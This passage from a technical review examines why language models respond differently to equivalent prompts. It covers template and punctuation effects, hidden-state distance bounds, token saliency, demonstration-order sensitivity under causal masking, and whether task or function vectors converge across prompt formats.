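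Spacing and punctuation are a bigger problem for the theory. A colon after "Review" is about equally likely whether the task is to judge sentiment or identify the topic, so it should barely change the log-odds between them. The Bayesian account therefore predicts little sensitivity to the colon, even with no demonstrations. Yet on Sclar and colleagues' stereotype task, removing the colons took Llama-2-7B from almost always wrong to mostly right. Layout might carry some information, since quizzes and forum posts look different, but hardly enough to explain a change of that size.

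That leaves two likelier explanations within the theory. The layout may affect ε_M, which need not shrink as examples accumulate, or it may change how much the model learns from each example, as in the illustration with two evidence rates. The theorems for shared instructions exclude the second possibility because they assume that the evidence from each demonstration does not depend on the template.

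The theory therefore fits changes of instruction better than changes of layout, which is consistent with the difference between Ajith et al.'s results on instructions and Sclar et al.'s on templates.

Researchers could distinguish these explanations by measuring log-odds instead of accuracy. They would need queries on which two plausible tasks give different answers, and the same pair of templates at every N. If a template has a one-time effect, the difference in log-odds between the two templates should stay constant until the probabilities are very close to 0 or 1. If each copy of the template adds to the effect, or the model learns at different rates under the two templates, the difference should grow roughly in proportion to N.

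## Inside the model: why equivalent prompts are processed differently

The Bayesian account assigns most layout effects to an error term, the gap between a real model and an ideal one, but doesn't explain what causes it. Studies of hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes for each position in the prompt at each layer, offer some explanations. Equivalent prompts can produce quite different hidden states, and overwriting those states changes the answer. But of the mechanisms these studies describe, researchers have tracked only the one behind order sensitivity as demonstrations are added.

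### Following a small change through the layers

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* treats the model as a mathematical function. If we cut the model at some layer, the layers below the cut produce a hidden state h, and the layers above it turn h into log π(y | h), the log-probability that the next token is y. Here y is usually the right answer.

Two equivalent prompts produce two states, h₀ and h₁. If these are close together, a first-order Taylor expansion estimates how much the output differs:

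```
log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ ∇log π(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)
```

The gradient, ∇log π, lists how fast the log-probability changes as each number in h changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product on the right can't be larger than the length of the gradient times the distance between the states:

```
| log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) | ≤ ‖∇log π(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖   (approximately)
```

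For example, if the gradient has length 0.02 and the states are 70 apart, the bound is 1.4, so the answer's probability could change by a factor of up to about 4.

The researchers measured both quantities in 11 models of up to 4 billion parameters, from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families. They combined the 12 templates from *ProSA* with 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice data sets. In Llama-3.2-3B, the gradient shrank from layer to layer, but the distance grew from almost zero to about 70, and the bound rose overall. An image classifier they trained for comparison instead brought images of the same class closer together until its last stage. The researchers conclude that language models are sensitive to prompts because the models push equivalent prompts apart instead of clustering them.

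The measurements don't establish this. The difference in output is the same whichever layer we split the model at, so a bound that rises with depth only gets looser. The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven. The researchers rescaled the image vectors to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart, but the distance of 70 must come from vectors that weren't rescaled. Hidden states usually get longer in later layers, which increases the distance between them even if the angle stays the same. A distance of 70 may also be too large for a first-order approximation to be accurate.

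An intervention gives better evidence. While the model processed one prompt, the researchers overwrote its hidden state at a chosen layer with the state from an equivalent prompt, then let the remaining layers run. In Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the right answer differed by 2.49 between prompts without the intervention, a factor of about 12. Overwriting the state a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the model reduced the difference to 1.66, 1.06 and 0.73 (a factor of about 2), respectively. The other models and data sets showed the same pattern.

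This is causal evidence that the hidden state carries the template's effect, but part of the result is guaranteed, because overwriting the state after the last layer would always remove the whole difference. Copying the states at every position would also have removed it, so the swap presumably covered only the last position. Later layers could then reintroduce the template's effect from the rest of the prompt. The experiment doesn't show that distance itself, rather than what the states represent, causes the sensitivity.

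The other findings are correlational. Within each model family, models with a higher average bound also had a higher sensitivity score, but each family has only two or three models. In nine of the 11 models, the template explained more of the variation in the answer's raw score than the question did. Some of this is the scoring problem again, because several templates end right after the last option, without "Answer:", where a letter is not the obvious next token. In most tests, typos moved the hidden state furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then paraphrases.

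None of the templates included demonstrations, but the bound suggests that demonstrations could help by making the model more confident, which shrinks the gradient. With two possible answers, the gradient with respect to their raw scores is proportional to the probability of the wrong one. If demonstrations raise the probability of the right answer from 60% to 96%, that gradient shrinks to a tenth, even if the two prompts' states stay equally far apart. This would fit Zhuo and colleagues' finding that confident answers depend less on the prompt. But demonstrations also repeat the template, which could push the states further apart. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* derives an exponential decay for a related gradient, but only down to the level of the model's error. Nobody appears to have measured both the gradient and the distance for ordinary templates as demonstrations are added.

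### Which words the output depends on

Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, looked at gradients for individual tokens. They define sensitivity differently, by keeping the prompt fixed and altering the query. For each query they generate n versions with some of the words changed, and count how many of the n + 1 predictions match the most common one, f_m:

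```
s = 1 − f_m / (n + 1)
```

If a model gives the same label to seven out of ten versions of a sentence, s is 0.3. Some versions may have a different correct label, so a score of zero isn't always ideal.

The experiments covered six models and eight kinds of prompt, mainly on five language-understanding tasks. Accuracy and sensitivity had a correlation of −0.88 when the models sampled their answers from the most probable tokens, and −0.55 when they always chose the most probable token. Sampling makes a low-confidence model vary its answers even when the query stays the same, so the stronger correlation probably reflects low confidence as well as sensitivity to the query.

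A token's saliency score is the size of the gradient of the answer's raw score with respect to that token. In GPT-JT-6B, with a prompt that included an instruction, tokens in the instruction and field names scored on average about three to five times as high as tokens in the query. This difference could help explain why small changes to a template matter so much.

Lu and colleagues argue that prompts with a larger gap between these two scores make the model less sensitive to changes in the query. The correlation between the gap and sensitivity was −0.76, but it depends heavily on a prompt that contained the right answer. Without that prompt, the correlation was −0.57 and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.083). Comparing the other two prompts task by task doesn't support the explanation. One had the smaller gap on all five tasks, so the model should have been more sensitive with it,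 but it was less sensitive on three.

This evidence is only correlational, and the saliency analysis doesn't vary the number of demonstrations. It also doesn't clearly imply what adding demonstrations would do, because even if the influence of each copy of the template fell in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of demonstrations, all N copies together could matter as much as before.

### The causal mask and the order of demonstrations

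Most current language models are causal: an attention mask stops each token from attending to later ones. The model therefore processes the first of ten demonstrations without the others, and the tenth with all nine before it. This means that a demonstration's representation depends on where it appears in the prompt, and the model uses these representations when it processes the query. In a prefix language model, every token in the prompt can attend to every other.

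Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models*, compared three prefix models with four causal ones. They tested each question with ten demonstrations in 20 random orders. Of the questions a model answered correctly by majority vote across the orders, they measured the share it got wrong in at least one order. On SST-5, which sorts film reviews into five grades of sentiment, this share was 7% to 19% for the prefix models and 45% to 58% for the causal ones. On MMLU, it was 10% to 11% for the prefix models and 18% to 25% for the causal ones.

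They also moved one demonstration through the prompt and compared the representations of one of its tokens at different positions. In Llama-2-7B-chat, the similarity between these representations fell as low as 0.55, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. In the prefix model Flan-T5-XL, it was usually above 0.90.

These comparisons are correlational, because the prefix models all come from the Flan family and also differ from the causal models in training and architecture. Flan-T5-XXL was the steadiest model on SST-5 but also the least accurate, at 36%, so it may have been steady because it favoured a few labels. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) tests the causal mask more directly, though on a toy task of undoing a shuffle. Removing the mask raised accuracy from chance to nearly perfect. *Positional Information Matters for Invariant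 In-Context Learning* (2023) points to positional encodings, which mark each token's position, as another possible cause of order sensitivity.

Xiang and colleagues tried to reduce the sensitivity without changing the mask. They fine-tuned a small set of added weights with two aims:

- Make a demonstration's representation in an early position resemble the one it gets in last place, where it can draw on all the others.
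- Make the final state before the answer similar for all orders.

On SST-5, training for the first aim alone cut the share of order-dependent questions in Llama-2-7B-chat from 57% to 27%, and training for both aims cut it to 16%. Accuracy by majority vote hardly changed. The first result is moderately good causal evidence, because that part of the training targets the representations that are the proposed cause. The second aim rewards consistency directly, so it could work whatever the cause. *PEARL* (2025) says the method has had limited success and is restricted to classification, but Xiang and colleagues also report large reductions on two tasks with numerical answers.

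They also tested different numbers of demonstrations, with the training always done on ten. The table gives the percentage of order-dependent questions on SST-5, before and after training:

| Model | 4 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 55.6 → 15.5 | 56.6 → 15.9 | 59.2 → 22.4 | 64.3 → 38.5 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 62.3 → 15.5 | 60.5 → 17.1 | 55.7 → 23.2 | 59.2 → 30.9 |
| Vicuna-7B | 35.3 → 11.0 | 46.9 → 12.3 | 46.6 → 20.0 | 52.1 → 26.6 |
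| Vicuna-13B | 51.6 → 22.5 | 52.4 → 22.3 | 55.8 → 25.3 | 54.7 → 37.4 |

In three of the four models, order sensitivity without the training was higher with 50 demonstrations than with four. The training also helped less in longer prompts. The sensitivity measure counts a question even if the model gets it wrong in only one order in 20, so it could stay high while most orders lead to the same answer. But the entropy of the answers, which takes every order into account, didn't fall consistently either.

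Bertsch and colleagues, by contrast, found that shuffling changed less than half as many predictions with 1,000 demonstrations as with ten. The decline may begin only after 50 demonstrations. The tasks may also matter, since extra demonstrations greatly improved accuracy in their experiments but raised it by at most 5 points on SST-5.

What happens as N grows depends on more than the mask. In *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023) analysed transformers with one particular setting of the weights. The prefix version reaches the best solution for linear regression. The causal version behaves like online gradient descent, which adjusts its estimate after each example and may never reach the best solution, even with unlimited examples. Such a process could preserve order effects. For example, if an estimate always moves a fifth of the way towards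 the newest example, that example has a weight of 20% whether there are ten examples or a thousand, whereas in a plain average its weight would be 1/N.

The causal mask explains why the order of demonstrations matters. *Batch-ICL* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2024) avoids order effects by running each demonstration in its own one-shot prompt and combining the effects on the query. The result can't depend on the order, and it was usually better than the result of an ordinary prompt with the demonstrations in a random order. However, every one-shot prompt still has the same template, so the method doesn't remove the effects of template details such as a colon, which the causal mask doesn't explain.

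### Do templates lead to the same representation of a task?

Researchers can often extract a vector that represents the task from a prompt with demonstrations. A task vector is the hidden state at the last separator, such as the arrow in "hot →". A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of a few attention heads, the components that move information between positions. Inserting either vector into a prompt with no demonstrations can make the model perform the task. If equivalent templates converged on the same vector as demonstrations were added, one likely source of template sensitivity would disappear.

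*From Compression to Expansion* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found that task vectors converge within a single template as demonstrations are added. The experiments used simple tasks, such as capitalising a letter or picking the last item in a list, with many different sets of demonstrations for each. The variance in task vectors between sets and the distance between the average vector and its estimated limit both fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations.

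But every prompt used the same arrow, and vectors can converge within each template without converging across templates. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the task vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations. If so, this could easily happen, because averaging the demonstrations doesn't cancel the effect of a template they all share.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared function vectors for seven relations, such as antonyms and cause and effect, across three prompt formats in four Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. The formats were open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice. For the same relation, vectors from open questions were nearly at right angles to those from multiple choice. In Llama-3.1-70B, vectors from the same type of question had an average similarity of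 0.90, even across different relations.

The researchers then added these vectors to prompts that mixed antonyms with translations into French. For the query "salty", the antonym vector from open English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French prompts mainly raised the probability of the beginnings of French words, and the vector from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 percentage points. This is causal evidence that function vectors encode both the task and the prompt's format.

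A largely separate set of heads represented the relation in a way that depended less on format. Vectors from those heads raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points regardless of which format they came from. But they had little effect in prompts without demonstrations, so they don't seem to be mainly responsible for starting the task.

These formats differ far more than "Review:" and "REVIEW -". A multiple-choice answer is a letter in brackets, so we would expect its vector to differ. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the more common view that function vectors are robust across prompt variations. The two can both be right if the vectors carry over between similar layouts but not between very different ones. Opiełka and colleagues used five demonstrations for open questions and three for multiple choice, so their results can't show whether the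 vectors would move closer together as N grows.

Instructions and demonstrations also work partly through different attention heads. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) identified the 20 most influential heads for each. The two lists shared only four heads in Llama-3.1-8B and seven in Llama-3.2-3B, though fewer than one would be expected by chance. Adding both kinds of function vector usually worked better than adding one, but in some cases adding the same vector twice worked about as well. If instructions act partly through separate heads, they might keep some of their influence when demonstrations are added. But *InstructEval* found that six demonstrations made the choice of instruction nearly irrelevant on most tasks, so separate heads evidently don't guarantee a lasting effect. Davidson and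 colleagues used a single template and tested only zero and ten demonstrations.

Template tokens may also matter because the model stores task information there. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors from prompts with eight demonstrations tended to work only when they came from the key colons. Changing a separator could therefore plausibly disrupt the task representation, but this finding isn't a test of that.

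*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) found that the information is spread more widely. A classifier could identify the task from the hidden states with 100% accuracy, but transplanting the state at a single position never transferred the task to another prompt. Transplanting the states at several positions in the output part of the template worked 96% of the time. So information that a classifier can read from a hidden state doesn't necessarily control the answer. Sclar and colleagues' classifier could identify a prompt's template almost perfectly, but the information it used may not control the answer either.

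No published study appears to test whether task representations converge across equivalent templates as the number of demonstrations grows. Researchers could test this with two templates that differ only in a separator. They would raise the number of demonstrations from one to several hundred and compare the distance between the two templates' average vectors with the distance between different tasks. They would also need to swap the states between templates, at several positions at once, to find out whether any remaining distance affects the model's answers.
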